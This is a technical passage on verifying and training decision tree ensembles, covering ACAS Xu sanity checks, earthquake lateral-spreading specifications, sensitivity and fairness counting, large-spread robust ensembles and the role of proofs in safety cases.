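Suppose an ensemble predicts a car's stopping distance in metres. The driver needs at least one second to react, so the prediction must be at least v, the car's speed in metres per second. For a box with speeds from 20 to 25, the checker could work as follows:

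- If the lower output bound is at least 25, return "pass".
- If the upper output bound is below 25, return "fail", because an input in the box with a speed of 25 violates the requirement.
- Otherwise, return "unsure", and VoTE splits the box.

Once every tree has split the box, the output bound is a single number, so one of the first two cases must apply. The engineer is responsible for this part of the proof. A checker that wrongly returned "pass" would make the result unsound even if the search were correct.

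With MILP and SMT solvers, too, the constraints that describe the ensemble stay the same from one requirement to the next, and the engineer adds the negation of the requirement being checked.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested this design on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. (The same 2021 paper also compares VoTE with Silva on identical models with the same time limit per image, which the 2020 experiment did not do. VoTE was faster on eight of the ten models and equally fast on the other two.)

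ACAS Xu advises the operator to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers computed a table that assigns a score to each of these five advisories in every situation, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Because the table takes up so much memory, other researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks, each responsible for a different part of the input domain. Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks.

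The networks' training data was not public, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani sampled the published networks instead:

1. For each of the 45 networks, they drew 2 million random inputs and recorded the network's advisory.
2. The networks were known to violate some of the requirements, so the researchers replaced every sample that broke one.
3. They trained a boosted ensemble of 200 trees of depth 10 on half of the samples, and tested it on the other half.

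All 45 ensembles had an accuracy above 95%. Plots of the advisories also looked much like those of the original networks.

Requirement 8 concerns situations in which the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The system must then either report "clear of conflict" or continue to advise a weak left turn. If s with a subscript is the score of an advisory and R8 is the set of these situations, the requirement is that

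for every x in R8, min(s_clear(x), s_weak left(x)) < min(s_weak right(x), s_strong left(x), s_strong right(x)).

A checker can return "pass" if at least one of the two permitted scores has an upper bound below the lower bounds of all three others. It can return "fail" if one of those three has an upper bound below the lower bounds of both permitted scores.

The table shows how many ensembles passed and failed each requirement. Some requirements apply to only one ensemble.

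| Requirement | Ensembles checked | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 and 4, each | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 5, 8 and 10, each | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 7 and 9, each | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most checks took about a second per ensemble on one processor core. Requirement 7 took about half a minute and requirement 8 about 10 minutes.

Seven of the 175 checks failed, although no training sample violated any requirement. Removing bad examples from the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model meets the requirements, because the data doesn't determine the model's output between samples. The study doesn't show that ordinary testing would have missed these failures, since the ensembles gave the wrong advisory on up to 5% of the held-out samples and some of those errors may have been violations. However, testing could not have proved that the models met the requirements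 in the other 168 checks.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the ten requirements sanity checks. They should hold, but they are not enough for a complete safety argument. For example, a model that always reported "clear of conflict" would meet requirement 8 but be useless for avoiding collisions.

### Four specifications for lateral spreading

Kumar applied an SMT solver to models that predict lateral spreading in earthquakes. An earlier model trained on Christchurch data was about 84% accurate, yet in some regions it predicted less risk as shaking became stronger. Kumar wrote four specifications that rule out this and other physically implausible behaviour. The score f is positive when the model predicts spreading, g is the groundwater depth in metres, ℓ is the distance to the nearest drop in kilometres, s is the slope in percent, and p is the peak acceleration as a multiple of gravity.

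| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A | No spreading where groundwater is deep | g > 5 ⇒ f ≤ 0 |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the score | p1 ≤ p2 ⇒ f(g, ℓ, s, p1) ≤ f(g, ℓ, s, p2) |
| C | No spreading far from a drop under weak shaking | ℓ > 2.5 and p < 0.35 ⇒ f ≤ 0 |
| D | As C, but only on flat ground | s < 0.1, ℓ > 2.5 and p < 0.35 ⇒ f ≤ 0 |

Kumar based the thresholds on what engineers know about the site. Earlier research found that the surface effects of liquefaction become negligible when the groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres, so the 5-metre threshold leaves a margin. No documented spreading in Christchurch extended as far as 2.5 kilometres, and the lowest acceleration at any site with confirmed spreading was 0.37. Other sites would need different thresholds. D follows from C, so checking D only shows whether a model that fails C also fails where spreading is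 least plausible.

B compares two inputs, so the solver needs two copies of the ensemble. It took 480 seconds on one model of 100 trees. Kumar found a faster proof, which checks each tree separately. If no tree's output falls as p rises, the sum of the outputs can't fall either. The 100 checks took 0.6 seconds in total. This method can prove B but can't refute it. If one tree's output falls by 1 at some threshold and another's rises by 2 at the same threshold, the first tree fails its check, but the sum still rises.

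### What constraints during training repaired

Kumar checked XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). An EBM is a sum of step functions, each depending on one or two features, so the same solver can handle it. Both support monotone constraints, which force the output to move in only one direction as a chosen feature increases.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
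| XGBoost, no constraints | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, constraints on g, ℓ and p | fails | proven | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| EBM, no constraints | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, constraint on p | fails | proven | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| EBM, constraints on all four features | fails | proven | proven | proven | 67.2% |

A constraint on p directly enforces B. The other specifications limit the score, and a monotone constraint controls only the direction in which the score moves, so the score can fall steadily with groundwater depth and still be positive at 5 metres. For example, the fully constrained EBM still predicted spreading, with a probability of 50.3%, at a site with groundwater at a depth of 5.003 metres and a drop 3 metres away.

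The constraints also lowered accuracy considerably. Kumar trained 33 variants and tested B on 120 sampled profiles for each. No variant with accuracy above 80% was free of violations on these profiles. For the EBM, the constraint on p alone accounted for 9.6 of the 12.9 percentage points lost. The reversed relationship between shaking and risk in the unconstrained models therefore helped them predict the test sites, which come from the same earthquake as the training sites. This reversal may reflect local conditions that the four features don't capture, such as soil type. If so, the constrained models might do better in other earthquakes, but Kumar didn't test this.

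About 58% of the sites had no spreading, so a model that never predicted spreading would satisfy all four specifications and be about 58% accurate. The fully constrained EBM is only about nine points more accurate. An engineer therefore has to consider accuracy and the specifications together.

Kumar recommends a loop of training, verifying, adding constraints and verifying again. The counterexamples can show the engineer what to fix and reveal failures that look reasonable in an ordinary explanation of the prediction. In one violation of A, the groundwater was 5.65 metres deep and the unconstrained XGBoost model predicted spreading with 91% confidence. SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features, attributed the score mainly to the short distance to a drop, followed by strong shaking and a steep slope. It ranked groundwater depth last, although that depth should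 have ruled out spreading.

### Grid search and the SMT solver

Kumar also searched for the violations of C in the unconstrained XGBoost model by testing inputs on a regular grid. With 200 values per feature, the grid had 1.6 billion points. Testing them took 184 seconds and found no violations, while the SMT solver found a counterexample in 0.19 seconds.

The violations lie in a strip where the distance is between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres and the slope is below 0.05%. This strip is 5 metres wide, while neighbouring grid points are about 16.5 metres apart in distance. Only 2% of the grid points had the distance and acceleration that C covers. If the tester had spread the same 200 values per feature over that region alone, neighbouring points would have been about 4 metres apart in distance, and the grid could well have hit the strip. The solver also proved C for the fully constrained EBM,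 which no grid could have done.

The violations of C may also matter little in practice. If the strip contains all of them, raising the distance threshold by 10 metres would make the model pass. The violations of A are more serious, because Kumar found counterexamples for every groundwater threshold tested between 3 and 6 metres. The table of passes and failures doesn't show this difference.

### Feature sensitivity

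Specification B compares two inputs that differ only in acceleration. Feature sensitivity extends this comparison to any chosen set of features S. An ensemble is sensitive to S if there are two inputs x and x′ such that

x and x′ have the same value for every feature outside S, and c(x) ≠ c(x′),

where c(x) is the predicted class. The alarm is sensitive to x1, for example, because (0.44, 0.80) gives an alert and (0.50, 0.80) doesn't. Local robustness fixes one input in advance, but here the verifier has to look for both inputs anywhere in the domain.

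Sensitivity is a defect only if the chosen features should not decide the outcome on their own, as with protected attributes such as race or gender in a loan decision. Two applicants who differ only in such an attribute but get different decisions are a counterexample to individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly.

For other features, it helps to exclude small differences near the decision boundary, so Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) take the model's confidence into account in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. Their slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, give the example of two 25-year-old male loan applicants. One spends 50,000 and the other 55,000, and the model confidently makes opposite decisions about them.

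Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. Their verifier uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are limits on weighted sums of true-or-false variables. The constraint that sums the alarm's leaf values in the MILP encoding has this form, with one variable per leaf. Users can accept less precision for a shorter running time. In experiments, the verifier outperformed existing approaches on a set of boosted ensembles.

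A solver can return pairs of inputs that would never occur, such as 20-year-old applicants with 30 years of work experience. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to search for pairs close to the training data. The extended method also handles models with more than two classes, and ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8.

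Pairs near the data are stronger evidence that users will encounter a problem. But if the verifier finds none there, the model may still be sensitive elsewhere, and in safety-critical work rare inputs can be the important ones. For example, only four training sites met the conditions of Kumar's specification C, so a search limited to inputs near the data might have missed violations of it.

### Counting sensitive regions

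One sensitive pair doesn't show how common such pairs are. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count them instead. They use the grid of cells that the ensemble's thresholds form. A cell is sensitive if there is another cell that meets three conditions:

1. Both cells have the same range for every feature outside S.
2. At most d thresholds separate them.
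3. Their outputs differ by more than a chosen gap G.

The alarm has nine cells. For S = {x1}, d = 1 and G = 2, all nine are sensitive, because moving into or out of the middle strip always changes the sum by 3. With G = 3, none are, because the change has to be larger than G. This definition does not depend on the predicted class. Changing x1 alone alters the class only when x2 is above 0.70, as it is in three of the nine cells. An engineer therefore has to choose G with care and should not read the number of sensitive cells as the number of wrong decisions.

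Naik and colleagues' tool, XCount, divides the task into subproblems. Each one fixes a pair of settings for the features in S, such as "left of the strip" and "inside the strip", and finds the cells whose outputs differ enough between the two. The same cell can turn up in several subproblems, so adding up their results would count it more than once. XCount avoids this by keeping a random sample of the sensitive cells:

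1. Before it samples from a subproblem, it removes any cells already in the sample that belong to this subproblem too.
2. It then adds each of the subproblem's cells with the same small probability p.
3. If the sample becomes too large, it discards about half of the cells and halves p.

At the end, it estimates the number of sensitive cells by dividing the sample size by p. If the sample contains 5,000 cells and p is 1/1,024, the estimate is about 5.1 million.

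XCount's estimate comes with a statistical guarantee. In the experiments, it had to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might allow a credit model to be sensitive in at most 1% of its input space. If XCount's estimate were 0.8%, the true figure would be at most 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89%, with at least 90% confidence. This is weaker than a proof, but the uncertainty comes from the tool's random choices, so the user can reduce it by running the tool for longer, without having to know how often each input occurs.

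XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The next best approach, which translated the problem for a general-purpose counting program, solved 721. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. However, XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, and many practical ensembles have more than that.

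Naik and colleagues also used the counts to study regularization, a penalty during training that discourages unnecessary splits. They trained models on census data with four levels of the penalty, which hardly affected accuracy. The number of sensitive cells tended to fall as the penalty increased. Because a model with fewer thresholds also has fewer cells to count, they counted cells for every model on a single grid built from the thresholds of all four.

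### The share of violating inputs

Cells can differ greatly in size, so a count of cells may not reflect how much of the input domain is affected. Changing x2 alone can alter the alarm's class in six of its nine cells (67%), but these cells cover 90% of the square. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measure this second quantity. They use the confidence-based definition of fairness that Athavale and colleagues introduced for neural networks, and calculate

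violating share = size of X_unfair / size of X_κ.

X_κ is the set of inputs that the model classifies with confidence above κ. X_unfair is the subset where changing a protected attribute can alter the predicted class. The engineer can allow small changes to the other attributes at the same time.

The tool BoxQTE uses an SMT solver to find pairs of leaf combinations that predict different classes and between them contain two inputs that violate fairness. For each pair, it computes the part of the first combination's box from which a permitted change leads into the second's. These parts may overlap, so BoxQTE measures their union. This is much easier than it would be for a neural network because the leaf combinations are boxes, which gives each part a simple shape.

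BoxQTE also gives bounds on the share while it is still running. Suppose that x1 is the protected attribute in the alarm and that every confidence level counts. Once the tool has checked the cells with x2 at most 0.58, which cover 58% of the square and contain no violations, the share must be between 0% and 42%. If it next checks the top left cell, which covers 13.5% of the square and consists entirely of violations, the lower bound rises to 13.5%. When all the cells are done, both bounds equal 30%. BoxQTE starts with the largest boxes because they narrow the range fastest.

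Zhao and colleagues tested XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3. In this table, only the protected attribute may change, and there is no confidence threshold.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Violating share | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8.2% | 102 s |
| Credit risk, gender | 2.2% | 31 s |
| Reoffending, gender | 1.5% | 34 s |
| Income, age | 0.36% | 26 s |
| Credit risk, age | 0.04% | 27 s |
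| Income, gender | 0% | under 0.1 s |

BoxQTE found the exact share within 10 minutes in all 25 configurations of the main experiment. The researchers compared it with a method they had adapted from work on neural networks, which keeps splitting any region that contains a violation. The best variant of that method finished in only 9 configurations. But these models are small, and the number of box pairs grows very quickly with the size of the ensemble.

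The 0% result for gender in the income data proves that changing the recorded gender alone never changes the prediction. The model could still treat men and women differently through related attributes, such as marital status.

If a requirement allows no exceptions, one counterexample is enough to reject the model, and finding one usually takes much less computation than measuring the share of inputs that violate the requirement. The share is more useful when almost every model has some violations. An engineer can use it to choose between models, check whether retraining has helped, or test a model against a permitted limit. It could also help the engineer distinguish a failure confined to a narrow strip, such as Kumar's violations of C, from one that affects a large region.

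Knowing the location of the violations also makes it easy to generate examples for retraining. For the credit model with age as the protected attribute, BoxQTE produced almost a million distinct violating inputs in 32 seconds. The best of four black-box fairness-testing tools found 1,930 in an hour.

A violating share gives every possible combination of attribute values the same weight, but real applicants are concentrated in a small part of the input domain. The share therefore does not measure the failure rate in service. A model with a share of 0.04% could treat more applicants unfairly than one with a share of 8% if its violations overlap more with that part of the domain.

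## Training ensembles that are easier to verify

Most of the methods so far start from a trained ensemble. An engineer who also controls the training can aim for a larger robust radius, so that the model meets the requirement at more inputs, or for an easier proof, so that a verifier can reach an answer quickly for every input. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, the robust forests that were fastest to train took about as long to verify as ordinary forests.

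### Scoring a split by its worst case

An ordinary training program picks the threshold that best separates the classes, often as measured by Gini impurity. For two classes, a group in which a share p of the points belongs to one class has an impurity of 2p(1 − p), which is 0 if all the points have the same class. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by their sizes.

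This score ignores how close the points are to the threshold. Suppose six training points have a single feature. The three at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.48 should give no alert, and the three at 0.52, 0.56 and 0.90 should give one. A threshold of 0.50 separates them perfectly, so its impurity is 0. But if each reading can be off by 0.05, the points at 0.48 and 0.52 can both cross the threshold. If they do, each side has two points of one class and one of the other, and the impurity is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.44.

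Robust training scores each threshold by the worst result that such crossings can produce:

| Threshold | Impurity | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

An ordinary training program chooses a threshold of 0.50, which classifies all six points correctly but is robust at only four. A robust one chooses 0.39, which misclassifies the point at 0.48 but is robust at the other five because no point lies within 0.05 of it.

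Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed this kind of scoring, along with a faster approximation, in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) and applied it to single trees and boosted ensembles. TREANT, a later method, accepts a wider range of scores and attackers, but *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that it has to run an iterative solver for every split. Vos and Verwer's GROOT, introduced in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), computes the worst-case Gini impurity exactly and adds only a fixed amount of work per candidate threshold. For systems that face attacks only some of the time, GROOT also has a parameter that sets how much accuracy on undisturbed inputs counts relative to robustness.

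These methods score one split at a time, so they don't guarantee that the whole ensemble is robust. Andriushchenko and Hein's Robust Boost instead builds robustness into the error measure that boosting minimizes, so each new tree makes the whole ensemble more robust. A verifier still has to check the result in either case.

### What robust training achieved in the 2025 comparison

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared eight training methods on six datasets. For each dataset, the researchers looked for a perturbation size at which an ordinary forest would lose about 10% of its accuracy. They then tuned every method for both accuracy and robust accuracy. Each cell in the table gives the median accuracy, then the median robust accuracy.

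| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97%, 86% | 97%, 86% | 94%, 83% |
| Ionosphere | 92%, 83% | 94%, 92% | 92%, 90% |
| German credit | 73%, 70% | 70%, 69% | 73%, 72% |
| Adult | 85%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 85%, 85% |
| Malware | 58%, 41% | 59%, 58% | 60%, 60% |
| Fraud | 77%, 10% | 77%, 76% | 78%, 78% |

GROOT's forests were at most three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, and on two datasets they were more accurate. They were much more robust on three datasets and no more robust on the other three. The tuning may partly explain the lack of improvement on those three, because it also favoured ordinary forests that happened to be robust.

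The fraud result needs caution because the ordinary forest lost 87% of its accuracy, far more than the 10% the researchers had aimed for, and it is unclear why. A model can also look robust because it predicts the most common class almost everywhere, and the researchers suspect that the ordinary boosted ensembles did this on the fraud data. An engineer should check whether GROOT and Robust Boost did too, since their accuracy hardly fell under perturbation.

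GROOT forests took 0.4 to 3.2 seconds to train, compared with at most 0.6 seconds for ordinary forests. Robust Boost took 11 seconds to 47 minutes. TREANT took 9 to 48 minutes on the three smallest datasets and exceeded the 48-hour limit for tuning, training and verification on the others. The boosted version of Chen and Zhang's method had a robust accuracy of 80% on Ionosphere, no better than ordinary boosting, and only 41% on the fraud data. Training on noisy copies was also unreliable, with 88% on Ionosphere but only 50% on German credit.

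### The large-spread condition

The comparison states that nobody had designed a training method for low verification time. In fact, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, had done so two years earlier. They train ensembles that meet a condition under which exact verification is fast even in the worst case. An ensemble is large-spread for a perturbation size ε if

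|v − v′| > 2ε

for every two thresholds v and v′ that different trees apply to the same feature. Thresholds within one tree can be as close together as the training program likes.

The factor of 2 is needed because an input may lie between the two thresholds. If the thresholds were exactly 2ε apart, a reading halfway between them could reach either one by falling or rising by ε. If they are further apart, no reading is within ε of both, so perturbing one feature can affect at most one tree.

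In the three-tree alarm, only trees A and B share a feature, x1. Their thresholds on it, 0.45 and 0.55, are 0.10 apart. The large-spread condition requires a gap of more than 2ε, so the alarm meets it for any ε below 0.05. The condition holds for ε = 0.04 and fails for ε = 0.10.

### Why the summed worst cases are exact

The sum of each tree's highest reachable leaf value is always a sound upper bound on the output, but it can be too high. For a large-spread ensemble and an L∞ region, it is exact. Calzavara and colleagues prove the main step, that perturbations aimed at different trees never need the same feature. The argument goes as follows:

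1. For each tree, take the reachable leaf with the highest value and the smallest perturbation that leads to it. This perturbation changes a feature only to move it across one of that tree's thresholds, which must be within ε of the original reading.
2. Suppose the perturbations for two trees changed the same feature. The reading would then be within ε of a threshold in each tree, so the two thresholds would be at most 2ε apart. The large-spread condition rules this out.
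3. The perturbations therefore change different features and can all be applied at once. No feature changes by more than ε, so the combined perturbation stays inside the L∞ region.
4. A change made for one tree doesn't disturb the others. If a reading is within ε of one tree's threshold, it is more than ε away from every other tree's thresholds on that feature and can't cross them.

One input therefore reaches the highest leaf in every tree, and its output equals the sum.

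At (0.57, 0.50) with ε = 0.04, x1 ranges from 0.53 to 0.61 and x2 from 0.46 to 0.54. Tree A can only give −2, tree B gives at most +1, and tree C can only give −1. The summed maximum is −2, which is exact because the ensemble outputs −2 at (0.57, 0.50).

The output at (0.54, 0.56) is −5. Raising x1 to 0.56 moves tree B from −2 to +1, and raising x2 to 0.59 moves tree C from −1 to +0.5. Neither change affects the other trees, so together they raise the output to −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is the summed maximum.

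Finding the best leaf in a single tree takes time proportional to its number of nodes, and adding up the results takes one step per tree, so the total time is proportional to N, the number of nodes in the ensemble. An ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes, but up to 64¹⁰¹ (about 10¹⁸²) leaf combinations.

### Forests that vote

The 2023 method uses forests in which each tree casts one vote and the majority wins. With m trees, where m is odd, an attacker must switch at least (m + 1)/2 votes to the wrong class. The verifier finds the smallest perturbation that makes each tree vote wrongly, sorts these perturbations by size, and combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest. Because every vote counts the same, no other choice of trees gives a smaller combined perturbation.

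Suppose a forest has five trees, and perturbations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would each flip the vote of a different tree. The attacker needs all three to change the majority vote. The perturbations change different features, so their combined size is 0.03 in L∞, 0.037 in L2 and 0.06 in L1. For ε = 0.04, the forest is robust in L1 but not in L2 or L∞. Sorting adds a little time, so the total is proportional to N + m log m under any of these distances.

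Ordinary forests rarely meet the condition. In preliminary experiments by Calzavara and colleagues, any two trees of an ordinary forest already violated it, because the trees kept using the same important features and often the same thresholds. The researchers also prove that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. Their training program therefore repairs the trees as it selects them:

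1. Train an ordinary forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and keep one at random.
2. Find the tree that conflicts with the kept trees on the fewest features.
3. Push the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts, and repeat if this creates new conflicts.
4. Keep the tree if all conflicts disappear within a set number of rounds. Otherwise discard it and try the next one.

The program can run out of trees before the forest is complete. Dividing the features into groups and training part of the forest on each group makes this less likely, but each tree can then use only some of the features. Training took at most 145 seconds for forests of up to 75 trees. It took 31 minutes on the web spam dataset with 101 trees and the largest perturbation size.

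The table compares forests of 101 depth-6 trees at the largest L∞ perturbation size for each dataset. Some figures are ranges because Silva, which checked the ordinary forests, could not decide every input within the limit of one second per input.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: robust | Large-spread: accuracy | Large-spread: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.015 | 96% | 50–52% | 92% | 89% |
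| Digits, 2 or 6 only | 0.015 | 99% | 62–72% | 99% | 94% |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 98% | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 81% | 85% | 82% |

All the large-spread forests were more robust, although the method doesn't train for robustness. When thresholds are far apart, a small perturbation is less likely to cause errors in many trees at once. On the malware data, the large-spread forest also relied more on categorical features, which small perturbations can't easily change.

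The new verifier took 129 seconds to check the forest trained with the new method for the digits 2 and 6 on the whole test set. Silva took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided with a limit of 60 seconds per image. With a limit of 10 minutes, 166 were still undecided. The two tools checked different models, so the speedup comes from the new training method and the new verifier together.

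### Boosted ensembles

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the method to trees that output scores instead of votes. Once a tree uses a threshold on some feature, the training program bars later trees from using any threshold within 2ε of it on that feature. Training is simpler because the program doesn't have to move thresholds afterwards, but it may run out of permitted splits and stop early.

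For L∞, verification takes time proportional to N, as shown above. The other distances are harder because a limited perturbation must be divided among the trees, which no longer count equally. Suppose an attacker can change two features. In one tree, changing both of its features shifts the score by 3, and changing one of them shifts it by 1. In another tree, changing one feature shifts the score by 2.5. Starting with the largest shift would use up both changes for a total of 3, but changing one feature in each tree gives 3.5.

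The paper proves that verification stays NP-hard for L0, L1, L2 and every other finite Lp distance. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. Each number becomes a tree with one comparison on its own feature. For L1, crossing the tree's threshold requires changing that feature by slightly less than the number, and raises the score by exactly the number. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 8, an attacker who can change the input by at most 8 in total can raise the score by 8 by choosing 3 and 5. If the target and the limit are both 10, the attacker can't reach the target, because 3 and 6 raise the score by only 9, and 5 and 6 require a total change of almost 11.

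The verifier solves this problem with a table. For L0, the table lists the largest possible shift in the score for the first tree, the first two trees and so on, for each number of changed features. With 100 trees of 64 leaves and three changed features, filling it in takes about 19,200 steps. For L1 and L2, the verifier first has to convert the distances to whole numbers, and each additional decimal place makes the table ten times larger. Rounding the distances down and the allowed total up can save time, and it can cause false alarms but never a false proof.

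Training must also meet a stricter condition under L0. No two trees may use the same feature, because an attacker who can set a feature to any value can cross all of its thresholds, however far apart they are.

The next table shows the results at the largest L∞ perturbation sizes. Silva had 10 seconds per input for the ordinary ensembles.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: robust | Large-spread: accuracy | Large-spread: robust |
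|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.015 | 97% | 47–89% | 97% | 88% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 only | 0.03 | 99% | 75–95% | 99% | 97% |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 99% | 61–97% | 99% | 96% |

For 500 web spam inputs at this size, verification took 4 seconds, compared with 2,142 seconds for Silva on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Under L0, verification took 2 seconds, compared with 902 seconds for a MILP solver. Silva was as fast or faster only on the digits.

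Large-spread ensembles can be less robust than ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST with an L1 perturbation size of 0.15, the large-spread ensemble was robust on 66% of the inputs and the ordinary one on 72%. The researchers had tuned both for accuracy alone. Since verification takes seconds, an engineer could verify every candidate during tuning and pick one that is both accurate and robust.

### How much accuracy the restriction costs

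Restricting a model to make it easier to verify can make it less accurate. In the 2023 results, the large-spread forest was 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on malware and 9 points less accurate on web spam, which is a lot for a safety-critical system.

Boosted ensembles lost much less accuracy, with no drop for L∞ and at most 3 points for L0 and L1. On web spam with ε = 0.0006, the boosted ensemble was 97% accurate and a voting forest of the same size was 85% accurate. The researchers attribute the difference to boosting, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. But the training program also changed to bar thresholds in advance instead of moving them after training, which may have helped too.

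Whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable also depends on how often perturbations occur. On the malware data, the ordinary forest was right on 98% of unperturbed inputs but robust on only 78%, while the large-spread forest scored 88% on both measures. The ordinary forest will make fewer mistakes if perturbations are rare, but the large-spread forest is better if the engineer has to assume the worst perturbation every time.

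The engineer also has to choose ε before training. If the sensors turn out to be noisier than expected, the sum of the worst cases is still a sound bound but may no longer be exact. The engineer may then have to retrain the model or use a general verifier.

The restriction could be more limiting when there are few features. Suppose a system has six features that each range from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.05. Thresholds in different trees must then be more than 0.10 apart, so at most ten trees can use any one feature. If every tree uses all six features, the ensemble can have at most ten trees, whereas the boosted collision models had 20 or 25. Results on the image and web spam datasets are weak evidence about such a system, because those datasets have between 254 and 784 features and their L∞ perturbation sizes were at most 0.03.

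Two Twitter datasets come closer, one with 15 features for detecting spam accounts and the other with 25 for detecting spam links. Their requirements limited how far the score could move, for example when a spammer changes one feature that is cheap to manipulate. The large-spread ensembles met all three requirements on every test input and were at most 2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. But spammers could cheaply manipulate only 8 of the 15 account features and 4 of the 25 link features, whereas sensor noise can affect every input of a collision detector.

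## What a proof contributes to a safety argument

A robustness proof is a statement about a mathematical model. Before it can help to show that a car or an aircraft is safe, an engineer has to connect it to the machine and its surroundings. Developers do this in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a collision detector verified around its test inputs, the argument needs these premises:

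1. Meeting the property prevents a hazard, which is a situation that could lead to harm.
2. Sensor errors in service stay within the perturbation size ε.
3. The situations the system meets in service fall inside the verified regions.
4. The deployed program gives the same outputs as the verified model.
5. The verifier's verdict is correct.
6. The remaining risks are acceptably low.

The probability that sensor error causes a wrong decision is at most the sum of the probabilities that premises 2 to 5 fail. If 1% of situations fall outside the verified regions, better sensors and a better verifier can't bring this limit below 1%.

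### Tracing the property to a hazard

One hazard is that a car with a collision detector doesn't brake when it is about to hit another vehicle. This happens if the detector mistakenly reports "no collision", and one possible cause is a sensor error. The corresponding property to prove is that no sensor error up to ε changes the detector's answer from "collision" to "no collision".

Local robustness includes this property, but it also rules out the opposite mistake, a false "collision" prediction. That could make the car brake hard for no reason, a different and perhaps less serious hazard. The collision study gives a single robustness figure for both mistakes, so it doesn't show how many of the failures are missed collisions. An engineer could get that number by verifying the two classes separately.

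Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that a successful proof can support a safety argument if engineers can trace the safety requirements to properties of the model's inputs and outputs. They also assume that the model is already known to do something useful, and treat the verified property as an additional constraint. Evidence of accuracy therefore has to come from elsewhere. Their most accurate random forest misclassified 5.5% of the test samples without added noise, and a robustness proof would not correct those errors. A car that used this forest would need some other safeguard against missed collisions.

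Small errors are only one kind of sensor problem. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers who certify aircraft software also evaluate equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. For example, a disconnected speed sensor might always read 0, which can be far outside the box around the true value. To cover this failure, the engineer could let the speed take any value in the verified region while the other readings vary by at most ε. The model may well fail this check, in which case the system needs another way to detect the broken sensor.

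### Basing ε on sensor error

ε should come from measurements of the sensors, but random errors usually have no hard limit. Suppose a reading's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. An ε of 0.05 is then five standard deviations, and the error exceeds it with a probability of about 6 in 10 million. A detector that takes six readings ten times per second takes 2.16 million readings in ten hours, so about one error larger than ε should be expected in that time.

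Such an error doesn't necessarily cause a wrong decision, but the proof doesn't cover it. ε would have to be just over 0.08 to reduce the expected number of larger errors to 10⁻⁹. This calculation also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution even eight standard deviations from the mean, which no realistic number of measurements could confirm.

The system can instead enforce a limit. Suppose two sensors measure the same speed, and the system rejects any pair of readings that differ by more than 0.04. If one sensor is accurate to within 0.01, the other can be off by at most 0.05 in any pair the system accepts. The argument then depends on the chance that both sensors fail in the same way, for example because of ice.

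The ε of 0.05 in the collision study was not based on measurements of physical sensors, because the data came from a simulator.

### How much of the domain local proofs cover

In the collision study, each box is 0.1 wide on all six features, so its volume is 0.1⁶, or one millionth. Four of the inputs run from 0 to 1 and two from −1 to 1, which gives the whole domain a volume of 1⁴ × 2² = 4. The 3,000 boxes therefore cover at most

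3,000 × 0.1⁶ / 4 = 0.00075, or 0.075%

of the domain. The true share is smaller if boxes overlap or extend beyond the edge of the domain. Only the boxes with a successful proof count, and for the most accurate forest these cover at most 0.022%.

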